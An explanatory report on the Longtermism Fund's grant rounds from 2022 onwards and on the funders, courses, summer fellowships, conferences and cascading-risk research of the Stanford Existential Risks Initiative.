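# The Longtermism Fund's first grants (2022) and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

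## The Longtermism Fund's first round, which included no grant to SERI

The Longtermism Fund was a charitable fund, open to donors of any size, that paid for work on threats to humanity's long-term future. It announced its first four grants, totalling $175,000, on 20 December 2022. None went to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which is also absent from every later list of recipients that the fund's managers have published.

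Giving What We Can and Longview Philanthropy launched the fund in August 2022. Giving What We Can encourages people to give a share of their income to highly effective charities, and over 12,000 people have pledged to do so. It came up with the idea for the fund and wrote its public reports. Longview, an adviser to major donors that Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, chose the grants. The fund is named after longtermism, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do now.

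SERI is a faculty and student programme at Stanford University that started in May 2020. It focuses on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. Much of its work is field-building, which means spending to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem rather than to fund particular research results.

### How Longview chose the grants

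*Announcing the Longtermism Fund* (Townsend, Sim and Kit, 2022) predicted that longtermism would become much better known, partly because of William MacAskill's forthcoming book *What We Owe The Future*. The fund was meant to give newcomers to the idea an easy way to donate. It would support larger organisations whose work donors could understand without much background, whereas EA Funds' similarly named Long-Term Future Fund mostly made small and medium grants to individuals and young organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund gave SERI $60,000 in 2021, which may be how the idea of a Longtermism Fund grant to SERI started, but nothing confirms this.

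Longview already spends thousands of hours a year looking for opportunities for the donors it advises, and it did not run a separate search for the fund. According to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the report on the first round, Longview generally started from the most cost-effective opportunities in that work and then picked the ones that suited the fund.

To suit the fund, an organisation had to reduce existential and catastrophic risks, or promote and apply longtermist ideas. It also had to have at least one of two other features. One was legibility, meaning that most donors interested in longtermism could understand the case for its cost-effectiveness. The other was that it would benefit from having many donors instead of a single large one. Townsend and colleagues gave the example of a group that promotes longtermist ideas to the general public, which might do better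 if many ordinary people funded it.

On the day the launch post appeared, Nuño Sempere asked in a comment whether the best opportunities would fall below the fund's bar for legibility, and suspected that they might. Linch, another commenter, replied that a skilled grantmaker could recognise a strong project that was hard to explain and pass it on to another funder. Townsend agreed with Linch, though he thought that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's smaller grants might be more cost-effective than a typical grant from the new fund. An organisation could therefore miss out on Longtermism Fund money because its case was hard to explain, without anyone having judged it weak.

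Longview also deliberately spread the first round's money across causes. Giving What We Can explained that even expert grantmakers were very unsure which risk the next dollar would do the most good on. The fund therefore supported work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, in amounts meant to represent how it might divide its money in future. It might have stopped spreading its money this way if one cause had proved clearly and persistently more cost-effective than the rest.

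When a commenter on the launch post asked about applications, Townsend answered that the fund would not take them at that stage, so SERI could not have applied and been turned down. The fund's reports name only the organisations that received money, so they don't show whether Longview ever considered SERI for the fund. The launch post named four organisations that the fund would probably have supported if it had been paying out that day, and SERI was not one of them. Two of the four, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence and the Council on Strategic Risks, received grants in December.

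### The four grants of December 2022

| Recipient | Amount | Share of the round | Planned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) | $70,000 | 40% | Graduate students, affiliated researchers and infrastructure for their research |
| SecureBio | $60,000 | 34% | Research scientists, an air sanitisation trial and a new policy unit |
| Rethink Priorities, General Longtermism Team | $30,000 | 17% | Researchers, including fellows, and research support |
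| Council on Strategic Risks, nuclear weapons policy work | $15,000 | 9% | Policy development, advocacy and fellowships |

CHAI is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Longview's reason for the grant was mostly about people. It cited CHAI's record of "training and enabling current and future alignment researchers" and of building alignment as an academic field, and it did not point to any particular research result. That is a field-building justification, for the largest grant in the round. Whatever the explanation for SERI's absence, it can't be that the fund objected to paying for the training of researchers at a university. (Two of the smaller grants also went partly towards fellows or fellowships.)

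SecureBio, led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT, works on the biological threats most likely to do permanent damage. Its work includes making it harder for bad actors to abuse DNA synthesis and detecting new pandemics very early. Longview pointed to SecureBio's "intense focus on the most extreme biological risks" and its record of developing promising ways to tackle them.

The Rethink Priorities team studied broader strategic questions, such as whether and how much longtermists should invest in new causes. Longview based this grant on the organisation's history of producing research that bears on real decisions and on its promising plans for existential risk. For the Council on Strategic Risks, Longview cited its focus on the most extreme nuclear risks, its ability to propose concrete policies that would make escalation to nuclear war less likely, and its good connections among security officials and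 experts in the United States and abroad.

Giving What We Can gave about a sentence of reasoning for each grant, without cost-effectiveness estimates. Apart from a general wish to spread money across causes, it did not explain why CHAI should get almost five times as much as the Council on Strategic Risks.

Giving What We Can also made a small error about timing when it stated that the grants would go out in January 2023. It withdrew that statement in a footnote to the forum version of its next report, *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023), because due diligence and grant agreements had still been under way when it made it. The correction affected only the payment date, not the four recipients.

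### Could a SERI grant be missing from the lists?

The fund's first four grants left very little money for one to SERI. They added up to exactly $175,000, and 295 donors had given the fund slightly more than that by the day of the announcement. Longview had set the grant amounts according to what the fund had received.

The same check works for the following round. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023), the report of August 2023, covers five grants:

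- $220,000 to ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities
- $110,000 for research at Harvard University on how AI models work internally
- $100,000 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme
- $80,000 to the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics
- $52,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace

Together with the first round, that makes $737,000 in grants. By then the fund had raised a little over $750,000 from 598 donors, so the published grants account for nearly all of that money.

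Giving What We Can also keeps what it calls a "full list" of the fund's grants. It has nine entries, four from December 2022 and five from August 2023, and SERI is not among them. The list stops too early to be complete, since Longview Philanthropy, in a summary of its 2024 report, named three more grants from 2023, to FAR.AI ($100,000), Blueprint Biosecurity ($50,000) and a joint project of Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute ($20,000). For the first round, though, it shows the same four grants as the original report.

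The 2024 grants did not include SERI either. More than half of that year's money, $733,000, went to six European civil society organisations that were helping to draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The rest went to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Pacific Forum and, for a second time, the Council on Strategic Risks.

The 2025 grants are harder to check because Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), which announced the fund's 2025 report, describes six grants by type without naming the recipients. They covered AI policy in the United States and Europe, including "talent pipelines" into government, talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and research on AI capabilities, biological misuse and the effects of AI on society. None of these sounds much like SERI, but the descriptions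 are too vague to rule it out.

A more serious gap concerns Longview's other work, which is much larger than the fund. In 2025 Longview directed over $50 million in total, while the fund's donors contributed $1.5 million. Most of the remainder goes through private funds and advice to individual donors, and Longview sends the reports on its private funds directly to the donors. On its page for the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, the fund's name since 2023, Giving What We Can warns that many of Longview's grant recommendations "are not public". A private donor could therefore have supported SERI on Longview's advice without any public record. There is no evidence that this happened, and such a donation would not have been a Longtermism Fund grant.

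### The 2023 evaluation

In November 2023 Giving What We Can published *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) as part of a project to check the grantmakers it recommends. The report disclosed a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had initiated the fund, asked Longview to run its grantmaking, and written its launch announcement and reports. Both organisations were projects of the same legal entity, Effective Ventures, and Townsend was one of the people who had announced the fund in 2022. Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications. Longview took full ownership and then renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund.

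The verdict was favourable. Townsend found that Longview consulted well-qualified outside advisers, thought about what would happen if it did not fund a project, and ranked its options against each other before paying for the best ones. He recommended the fund to donors, and found no clear reason to prefer either it or the Long-Term Future Fund for an extra dollar. I'd put only moderate weight on this

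 verdict, given the conflict of interest and the conditions of the work. Giving What We Can had about ten researcher-days for each organisation it evaluated, and only part of that went into direct evaluation. For several of the fund's grants Townsend saw nearly all of Longview's internal case, but for the others he saw only what Longview had told donors. He also found that the investigations varied in depth, with very little discussion of the size of at least one grant.

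In almost every case where Townsend could see Longview's internal reasoning, Longview had considered possible downsides or the case against the grant. The public reports included none of this, and he blamed much of the omission on Giving What We Can, which had written them. His criticism applies to the first four grants, so the published reasons for funding CHAI or SecureBio give only the case in favour. He did not report finding any undisclosed grants.

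Townsend also considered how much difference the fund's grants made, given that many of them were fungible. A fungible grant leads other funders to give the recipient less, which frees some of their money for other uses. If another funder would have given CHAI $70,000 but held back because the Longtermism Fund had already given that amount, CHAI's budget would be the same either way, and the effect of the fund's donation would depend on where the other funder spent its $70,000.

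Townsend and colleagues had acknowledged this at the launch and did not think it a serious problem. They argued that freeing up money for other funders was good as long as the donor shared those funders' values, and they advised donors who didn't to consider giving elsewhere. They also argued that extra money lets the funders as a group support projects that would otherwise fall just short. The 2023 evaluation broadly accepted this, provided that Longview coordinated well with the other funders. Townsend saw a lot of indirect evidence of such coordination but had not checked detailed examples. He judged the fund more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to displace money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that also supported SERI. In principle, a donation to the Longtermism Fund could therefore have freed money that ended up at SERI, but nobody could trace such an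 effect, and it would not count as a grant.

### Closure in 2026

Longview Philanthropy stopped accepting new donations to the fund in 2026. It reported more than 2,000 donors and more than $3.5 million in grants since August 2022 in the closing notice on its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page. The first round was about 5% of that grant money. Published grants up to the end of 2024 come to roughly $2.2 million, and the remaining $1.3 million or so is close to what donors gave in 2025.

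Longview explained that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained time and attention, while its comparative advantage is in advising major donors. Donations that reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026 would still count towards a last round of grants, and Longview planned to publish a final report later in the year. The Long-Term Future Fund closed at around the same time. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a somewhat different scope.

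## Who funded SERI, and for what reasons

SERI's largest known funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which began its support a few months before SERI existed. In December 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, it recommended $250,000 for Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, who were teaching a Stanford course called "Preventing Human Extinction". Luby is a professor of medicine who works on infectious diseases, and Edwards is a senior research scholar and a lead author for the UN's climate panel. They planned to spend the money on student research and a speaker series, and later became SERI's co-directors.

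A much larger grant of $1.5 million over two years followed in January 2021, when SERI was eight months old. Several other donors gave SERI smaller sums in its first year or so.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Paid to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Stanford University | Student education, student research, speaker series |
| Late 2020 | Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb | $69,000 and $56,000 (recommended) | Stanford University | General support |
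| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $1,500,000 over two years | SERI | Student fellowships, research, careers, speakers, faculty |
| Early 2021 | Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb | $333,000 and $14,000 (recommended) | BERI | BERI's collaboration with SERI |
| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $60,000 | BERI | General support |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Up to $24,000 | SERI | Copies of *The Precipice* |
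| March or May 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $210,000 | BERI | Summer fellowship stipends |
| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $400,000 | BERI | Summer fellowships |
| Probably November 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $630,000 | SERI | General support |

BERI is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that pays for things university research groups cannot easily buy through their universities. Grants for MATS, the AI alignment training programme that began at SERI, were separate. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* lists an early set of these grants totalling $195,000.

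The amount of one grant and the date of another are less certain than the rest. Open Philanthropy recommended up to $24,000 to reimburse SERI for copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, which SERI was giving to people who attended its conference. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the same grant at $9,931, presumably what the books cost. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates the $210,000 grant for summer stipends to May 2021, but Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, which covers the renewal a year later, dates the original grant to March.

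Open Philanthropy described the $630,000 gift without saying when it was made. In its chronological list of grants, the gift comes directly after one to Fiocruz, a Brazilian research institute, and Good Ventures' *Grants Database* dates that grant and those around it to November 2023.

Open Philanthropy lists only the $1.5 million and the $630,000 under SERI's name. A search of its grants for SERI would therefore miss the fellowship money, which is listed under BERI, and the first $250,000, which is listed under Stanford University. The Longtermism Fund could in principle also have listed a grant for SERI under another name, but it named neither BERI nor Stanford as a recipient up to the end of 2024.

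### What the larger donors said about their reasons

Open Philanthropy published very little about why it supported SERI. For the two education grants, it described how Luby and Edwards planned to use the money. For the 2022 fellowships, it added that the programme tried to match promising students with mentors in existential risk reduction. Its only stated reason for the $630,000 was that the gift fitted its work on growing and empowering the community focused on global catastrophic risks. This is field-building, as the earlier grants were, but Open Philanthropy did not say how well SERI had done at it or what might go wrong. The repeated grants suggest that it was satisfied, but don't show why.

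There is even less evidence of why Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, funded SERI. Both gave through rounds organised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists their donations separately from its own. In that round, the $125,000 for SERI came from Tallinn and McCaleb, while the fund's own money went to eight other organisations.

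In each round, six evaluators (the fund calls them Recommenders) gave a marginal value function for every applicant. This is an estimate of how much good an extra dollar would do, depending on how much money the applicant already has from the round. The donors then gave similar functions for how much they wanted to defer to each evaluator. The fund could use both sets of functions to simulate many ways of delegating the decision, and the donors could make some final adjustments to the amounts.

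This process produces a figure for each organisation without any written argument, so the fund published no reasons for supporting SERI. The process favours organisations that at least one evaluator is excited about, so the figures don't represent the evaluators' average opinion. But each evaluator could veto the round's public endorsement of a grant, and none did so for SERI in either round.

In the following round, Tallinn and McCaleb funded BERI's collaboration with SERI instead of paying Stanford. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $333,000 from Tallinn and $14,000 from McCaleb. In both announcements, the fund warned that some grants might not happen if they proved difficult or slow to finalise, so these are the amounts the donors intended to give, which may differ from what they paid. SERI does not appear in the lists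 for the next three rounds, from the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) to its *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). The lists include only recipients, so SERI may not have applied.

### Why so much of the money went through BERI

BERI, which Andrew Critch founded in 2017, offers free services to university groups. Donors who want to help a group give money to BERI instead of the university. BERI then buys equipment or hires people itself, so the group doesn't have to put the purchase through the university's system. BERI says it commonly pays for equipment, software, food, travel and expert research help, and that it has provided over $6 million of support since 2017 to projects at Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere.

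The advantage is partly speed. In 2017 CHAI, the Berkeley centre that later received the Longtermism Fund's largest first-round grant, was arranging its first conference at short notice and needed help setting up outside business hours, when Berkeley's staff were unavailable. BERI (2017) reported in a grant proposal that it had quickly hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a contracted web developer while the centre was hiring its own through the university.

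Open Philanthropy described BERI's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". The clearest example for SERI is the summer fellowship, for which BERI received the $210,000 that paid the fellows' stipends.

Using BERI means some of the money has to support BERI itself. For instance, the Long-Term Future Fund's grant for SERI included a contribution to BERI's core operations.

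### The Long-Term Future Fund's $60,000

This was one of the smaller grants, but it came with the fullest explanation that any of SERI's funders published. Ozzie Gooen, a temporary manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote it for the 2021 payout report from EA Funds. He listed the planned uses:

- stipends and support for researchers for about a year
- seed grants for graduate students working on existential risk
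- a spring conference
- future Stanford courses on existential risk
- miscellaneous costs and BERI's core operations

Gooen called the grant "a fairly easy bet". SERI had 12 undergraduate affiliates, a lot of activity and what looked to him like a strong group of mentors. He also thought that Stanford's effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, had been successful and still looked promising. He asked a few people close to that community about SERI and got glowing reviews. These reviews are fairly weak evidence because people close to a student community are likely to think well of its projects.

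He was also enthusiastic about BERI. He had used it to pay contractors for Foretold.io, a forecasting project of his, and was confident that he could not have paid them without it. In his experience, the most prestigious universities sometimes have the most restrictive funding rules, which would make BERI especially useful at a place like Stanford.

Gooen guessed that a dollar given to BERI for a group's benefit does somewhat more good than an extra dollar given to the group directly. Such grants typically pay for part-time help with small operational tasks across many projects, and he considered making existing projects run more smoothly a rather safe use of money. This argument seems reasonable for BERI in general but fits the SERI grant only loosely, because most of the planned uses were stipends, seed grants, a conference and courses, whose value depends on whether SERI picks good people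 and teaches them well.

Open Philanthropy was already funding SERI, but both Open Philanthropy and BERI wanted it to have a more diverse set of funders. Gooen's doubts were mainly about whether the Long-Term Future Fund would add diversity, not about SERI itself. The fund could easily defer to Open Philanthropy about which groups deserved money, which would give SERI a second source of income without a second independent judgement of its work. He thought this would defeat the main purpose of having several funders.

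Gooen also worried more generally about small grants to large organisations. He estimated that a $20,000 project might take 10 hours to evaluate, while a $4 million project could easily take over 60, even if it asked the fund for only $20,000. Small grants also give a funder little influence over the rest of an organisation's budget. An organisation could win support with a few projects the fund loved while spending most of its money on others the fund would have turned down. Gooen judged that SERI was still small enough for the grant to make sense.

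The concern about independent judgement was a good one, and it applies beyond this grant. Oliver Habryka, who managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, was also one of the six evaluators in both rounds that recommended money for SERI. In the second of those rounds, Tallinn was also due to give $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund. So SERI's funders were less separate than a list of their names would suggest. Adding up their grants could also count some money twice, if any of Tallinn's donation to the fund ended up in its $60,000.

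In the same report, Gooen explained a grant to a new summer research programme in Switzerland, and wrote that he expected SERI's summer programme to do about as well as an earlier one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought the Oxford programme had been quite good but too small. But the projects that students complete in such programmes often didn't seem directly useful to him, and he valued them more as a sign of what the students might do later.

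### Founders Pledge's case for SERI

The argument about later careers is also central to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation that Founders Pledge wrote after SERI's April 2021 conference. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give part of their earnings to charity. It hoped SERI would build an academic field around existential risk and produce a steady supply of experts, and that some students would become leading scholars or policymakers.

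Stanford's standing was a large part of the case for funding SERI. SERI belongs to the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which has close ties to government. Founders Pledge mentioned that Condoleezza Rice, later US Secretary of State, began her career with a CISAC fellowship. It also argued that Stanford's name gives SERI credibility and helps it bring important people together, citing speakers at the 2021 conference such as the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO.

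Founders Pledge compared SERI to a start-up. It thought that money would have more effect because SERI was young, and an early donor might help it grow into an influential research institution. If SERI succeeded, other universities might follow, since administrators at top universities look at what their peers are doing when they decide which new programmes to support.

SERI needed about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral fellow and about the same for part of Edwards's salary. The fellow would research existential risks and teach one or two undergraduate courses. Founders Pledge thought that such a prestigious post might also persuade more doctoral students to choose applied work on these risks, which many put off because academics tend to regard it as undemanding. Edwards had no tenured position at Stanford and relied on grants and gifts. Open Philanthropy's $1.5 million was already partly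 for faculty support, so a donation towards his salary might have freed some of that money for other uses. Founders Pledge did not discuss this possibility.

It also acknowledged that SERI had no long track record and might be a riskier choice than an established institute. SERI's effects would probably be slow and diffuse, because an undergraduate who became interested in existential risk through SERI might not be able to do much about it for many years, and SERI would be only one of many influences on that person's career.

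These doubts weaken the case for a pipeline quite a lot. If nobody can tell for years whether SERI changed a student's career, a donor has to rely on the judgement of people who know the programme. Founders Pledge relied heavily on its research partner, Open Philanthropy, and thanked it for its expertise and background research. (It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge.) Founders Pledge's own contribution was to say that, after two years' experience, it found it "plausible" that SERI could help convince students to work on these risks. It did not estimate how many students that might be or what each would cost, so its recommendation adds less to Open Philanthropy's support than a fully separate evaluation would have.

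### The scale of SERI's funding

The Longtermism Fund's first round totaled $175,000. Open Philanthropy's January 2021 grant to SERI was more than eight times that amount, and its June 2022 grant for the summer fellowships was more than twice that amount. One year of the postdoctoral post that SERI wanted would have cost 57% of the round.

SERI was therefore well funded by the Longtermism Fund's standards, but its funding was perhaps not very secure. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant was close to its end when the fund announced its first round, and Open Philanthropy's next known gift for SERI's general support came about eleven months later. SERI may still have had money left from the earlier grant, so the gap doesn't show that it was short of funds.

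## SERI's courses, summer fellowships and conferences

SERI grew out of a course for first-year students. In the summer of 2017, Stephen Luby emailed Paul Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask if he wanted to teach a class on preventing human extinction. Edwards agreed within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). They first taught the class in spring 2019. Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020) reported that they had expected about 40 students and got almost 100.

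Stanford's effective altruism group and Open Philanthropy contacted Luby and Edwards, and they began discussing how to help students who wanted to work on these risks. SERI launched on 15 May 2020. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described it as an alliance between CISAC, Stanford Global Health, the Science, Technology and Society programme that Edwards directed, and the local effective altruism community. SERI started with around 20 undergraduates, including former students of the course and members of the effective altruism group.

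### The course

The course "Preventing Human Extinction" covers nuclear war, infectious disease, climate change and AI. Its spring 2020 syllabus (Edwards and Luby, 2020) devoted two lectures to each. The first AI lecture covered present and near-term systems and the prospects for more general ones, with readings on autonomous weapons and China's AI ambitions. The second covered superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and why humanity might get little chance to learn from its mistakes with it.

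Much of the course is about why people find extinction hard to take seriously. One reason is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to things that come easily to mind, which a nuclear winter doesn't because nobody has experienced one. Luby and Edwards assign some fiction partly because a story can make an unfamiliar catastrophe easier to picture. They also discourage students from looking for a single fix, and call the many partial measures that such problems need "silver buckshot".

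In 2020, written work for a single term-long project made up 60% of the grade. Students chose a threat, worked out how it might come about, and looked for ways to reduce it. One student studied a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another studied a misaligned AI system. The class met online that spring because of COVID-19, which Luby and Edwards did not consider an existential threat. They thought an engineered disease was more likely to be one.

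The course still seems to be running. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* page lists it under a new code, COLLEGE 107. The description closely follows the one from 2020 but adds political and economic barriers to the obstacles that students examine. The original course led to a new track in the Science, Technology and Society major, "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions". The track's scope is wider than SERI's, since it includes disasters such as a large Bay Area earthquake.

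### How the summer fellowship works

SERI's first project was a summer programme in which students did full-time research, and Open Philanthropy funded their stipends. Applicants first write a proposal of under 500 words. *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program* asks for a research question, a method, an argument that the project would reduce the risk of a global or existential catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts.

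Under the third requirement, a project about climate change or AI can still be out of scope. For example, SERI would consider a study of what climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering, but not a study of how climate change affects health in California. SERI also warns applicants against questions that nobody could answer in ten weeks, such as which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics.

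Each fellow works with a mentor. The Stanford Daily gave differing accounts of how fellows were paired with mentors in the first year. In May 2020 it reported that students had to find a mentor to apply, and in June that SERI matched applicants with mentors who had experience with their chosen risk. SERI may have done some of both. In more recent years, mentors have been faculty members, postdoctoral researchers or industry experts, who advise their fellows every week.

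In its call for summer 2026, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative offered fellows $8,000 for ten weeks, compared with $7,500 in 2020, a rise of less than 7% that did not keep up with inflation. Fellows had to work full-time on the Stanford campus, attend weekly forums, and produce a poster and a presentation at the end. The call didn't require a paper, so a fellow could finish a project without publishing one.

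SERI has changed its mind several times about who can take part:

| Summer | Who could apply | Format | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Stanford students | Ten weeks, remote | 10 to 20 planned |
| 2021 | Applicants worldwide | Ten weeks, remote | Unknown |
| Probably 2022 or 2023 | Included people outside Stanford | Twelve weeks, in Berkeley and remote | 30 |
| 2025 | Stanford students | Ten weeks | Unknown |
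| 2026 | Stanford students | Ten weeks, on campus | Unknown |

The 2021 expansion happened partly because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was not running its own summer fellowship that year. Its researchers and staff offered to help SERI run a programme instead, according to the forum post *Summer research internship* (2021), which advertised the places.

The later programme in Berkeley was more elaborate. An assistant organiser wrote in the Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk* that the team rented and furnished an office, ran online events for fellows elsewhere in the United States and in Europe, and flew the remote fellows in for a three-day retreat. By 2025 SERI had gone back to accepting only Stanford students, according to its *SERI Summer Fellowship* page, and did not publicly explain the change. The restriction fits the programme's later emphasis on a community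 that meets in person, but it means that SERI now draws on a much smaller pool of people.

Demand within Stanford is still high. The 2026 call drew 164 applications. If SERI took 10 to 20 fellows, as it planned in 2020, it would have accepted roughly 6% to 12% of applicants.

### What the fellows worked on

Projects from the first summer included a study of the nuclear hotline and an attempt to forecast AI takeoff speeds, which Founders Pledge mentioned in its recommendation. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It matters for policy because a fast takeoff would leave governments little time to react.

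The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* page features nine projects, at least two of which are about AI. "Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning" dealt with inferring what several agents want from how they behave. It focused on suboptimal demonstrations, in which the agents make mistakes, so their behaviour is a less reliable guide to their goals. Another project studied China's "national-team" approach to AI policy. A third, on how self-enforcing treaties could reduce the risk from technology races, may also have been partly about AI. Such a treaty gives each country its own reasons to comply, which is useful when no outside authority can punish cheating.

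Other fellows modelled an outbreak of a hypothetical H5N1 bird flu that spreads between people, or tried to design balanced diets from foods that people could still produce if something blocked much of the sunlight. Both projects fit SERI's advice to concentrate on worst cases. "Novel Ecosystems: The New Normal and Management Approaches" fits that advice less clearly, judging by its title.

SERI's page lists the projects' titles but not their methods or findings, and doesn't show which were later published. It is therefore good evidence of the range of subjects, but little evidence of the quality of the research. SERI also chose which nine projects to feature, so an average project may have been weaker.

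### The conferences

SERI held its first conference online on 17 and 18 April 2021. Several speakers had some connection to SERI's funding or to the Longtermism Fund. *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* (kuhanj, 2021) lists Jaan Tallinn; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy; Kevin Esvelt of SecureBio, which the Longtermism Fund later supported; and Natalie Cargill, the founder of Longview. Cargill therefore knew about SERI about 20 months before the fund announced its first grants, so it is unlikely that SERI missed out simply because Longview had never heard of it.

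The third annual conference, in April 2023, was larger, with more than 40 speakers in addition to the keynotes. Its theme was how one risk can amplify or reduce another. The programme also included disagreement about the field's assumptions, with discussions of "the ethics of radical longtermism", according to SERI's *Stanford Existential Risks Conference, April 20-22, 2023* page. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism, contributed a paper to the proceedings.

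The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's proceedings *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* contain 19 papers besides the introduction and conclusion. Only two have AI in their titles, one on its psychological effects and public health and the other on the long-term social effects of unfair AI systems. More are about governance, including one that proposes an international panel on global catastrophic risks. SERI also published proceedings for its 2024 conference.

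In 2025 SERI switched to a one-day symposium with experts mainly from the Bay Area. The announcement *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* offered 180 free in-person places and a live stream.

AI had a larger role in the symposium of 3 April 2026, which was on emerging technologies. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the opening talk, and two of the other seven main sessions covered AI, one on geopolitics and one on its effects on society. Two sessions on biodefence had speakers from SecureBio and Blueprint Biosecurity, both of which had received Longtermism Fund grants. The programme in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* included a poster session, and the forum announcement *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* advertised a first chance to see student research.

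### The Stanford Cascading Risk Study

SERI also did its own research on the theme of the 2023 conference. Trond Arne Undheim, a research fellow at SERI, ran the Stanford Cascading Risk Study from day to day, with Luby as principal investigator. They wanted to find out what happens when disasters make each other worse, which researchers can miss if they study each risk separately. They used a survey, written scenarios, focus groups and a board game.

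*Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports survey responses from 145 people. They did not consider human extinction a relevant concern for 2075, but were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Technology worried them most, particularly AI, biotechnology and the combination of the two.

Undheim called this an expert sample, but he used the term broadly. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* page was open to futurists, activists, executives, students and people whom such risks might affect, and anyone who saw the invitation could volunteer. The survey also included short descriptions of five catastrophic futures, two of which were about runaway AI and escaped synthetic biology. This may have made people more worried about those technologies. Respondents' relaxed answer about 2075 is more interesting, though, because they had read several stories in which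 civilisation had collapsed by then.

Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio*, then tried to put numbers on the five scenarios. (The other three were a world war, a climate catastrophe, and a long boom that ends in collapse.) Open Philanthropy funded the work. They chose 19 indicators of technology, the economy, governance, social conditions, health and the environment, and used past data to project each of them to 2075. They expressed the shocks as changes in the compound annual growth rate, which is the steady yearly rate that would take a quantity from its starting value to its final one over $n$ years:

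$$\text{CAGR} = \left(\frac{V_{\text{end}}}{V_{\text{start}}}\right)^{1/n} - 1$$

A large shock changed this rate by 50% and a medium one by 30%. For most single disasters, growth slowed but stayed positive. For example, a hypothetical economy that grows by 3% a year roughly doubles in 25 years. If a large shock halves its growth rate to 1.5%, it still grows by about 45% over the same period.

Undheim and Ahmad assumed much worse outcomes for combined disasters, with negative growth rates and very little recovery before 2075. If the economy in the example shrank by 1.5% a year, it would be almost a third smaller after 25 years. They increased the damage by up to another 30% for a "monster" scenario in which all the disasters happen.

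Undheim and Ahmad found that the world would recover from a single catastrophe within about 25 years, but that several in quick succession around 2050 would leave no visible recovery by 2075. The number of disasters this takes depends heavily on how they interact. When Undheim and Ahmad assumed that the damage simply added up, severe effects began only after five to seven disasters. With a modest interaction, three to five were enough. The paper's conclusion puts the number at "two or more".

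The lack of recovery is mostly an assumption of the model, because Undheim and Ahmad limited the rebound in the combined scenarios. Their paper is therefore useful for showing what would follow if disasters strongly amplified each other, but it provides little evidence that they would. Some of the single scenarios are also hard to believe. In the war scenario, GDP is 80% below its 2025 level in 2070 but returns to about the 2025 level by 2075, which would require growth of around 38% a year just after a nuclear winter.

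The paper's model tracks economic decline and does not estimate deaths, although the paper refers to "humanity's extinction". Undheim and Ahmad acknowledged that even the monster scenario does not end in extinction, and they recommended that future models include mortality and many more indicators.

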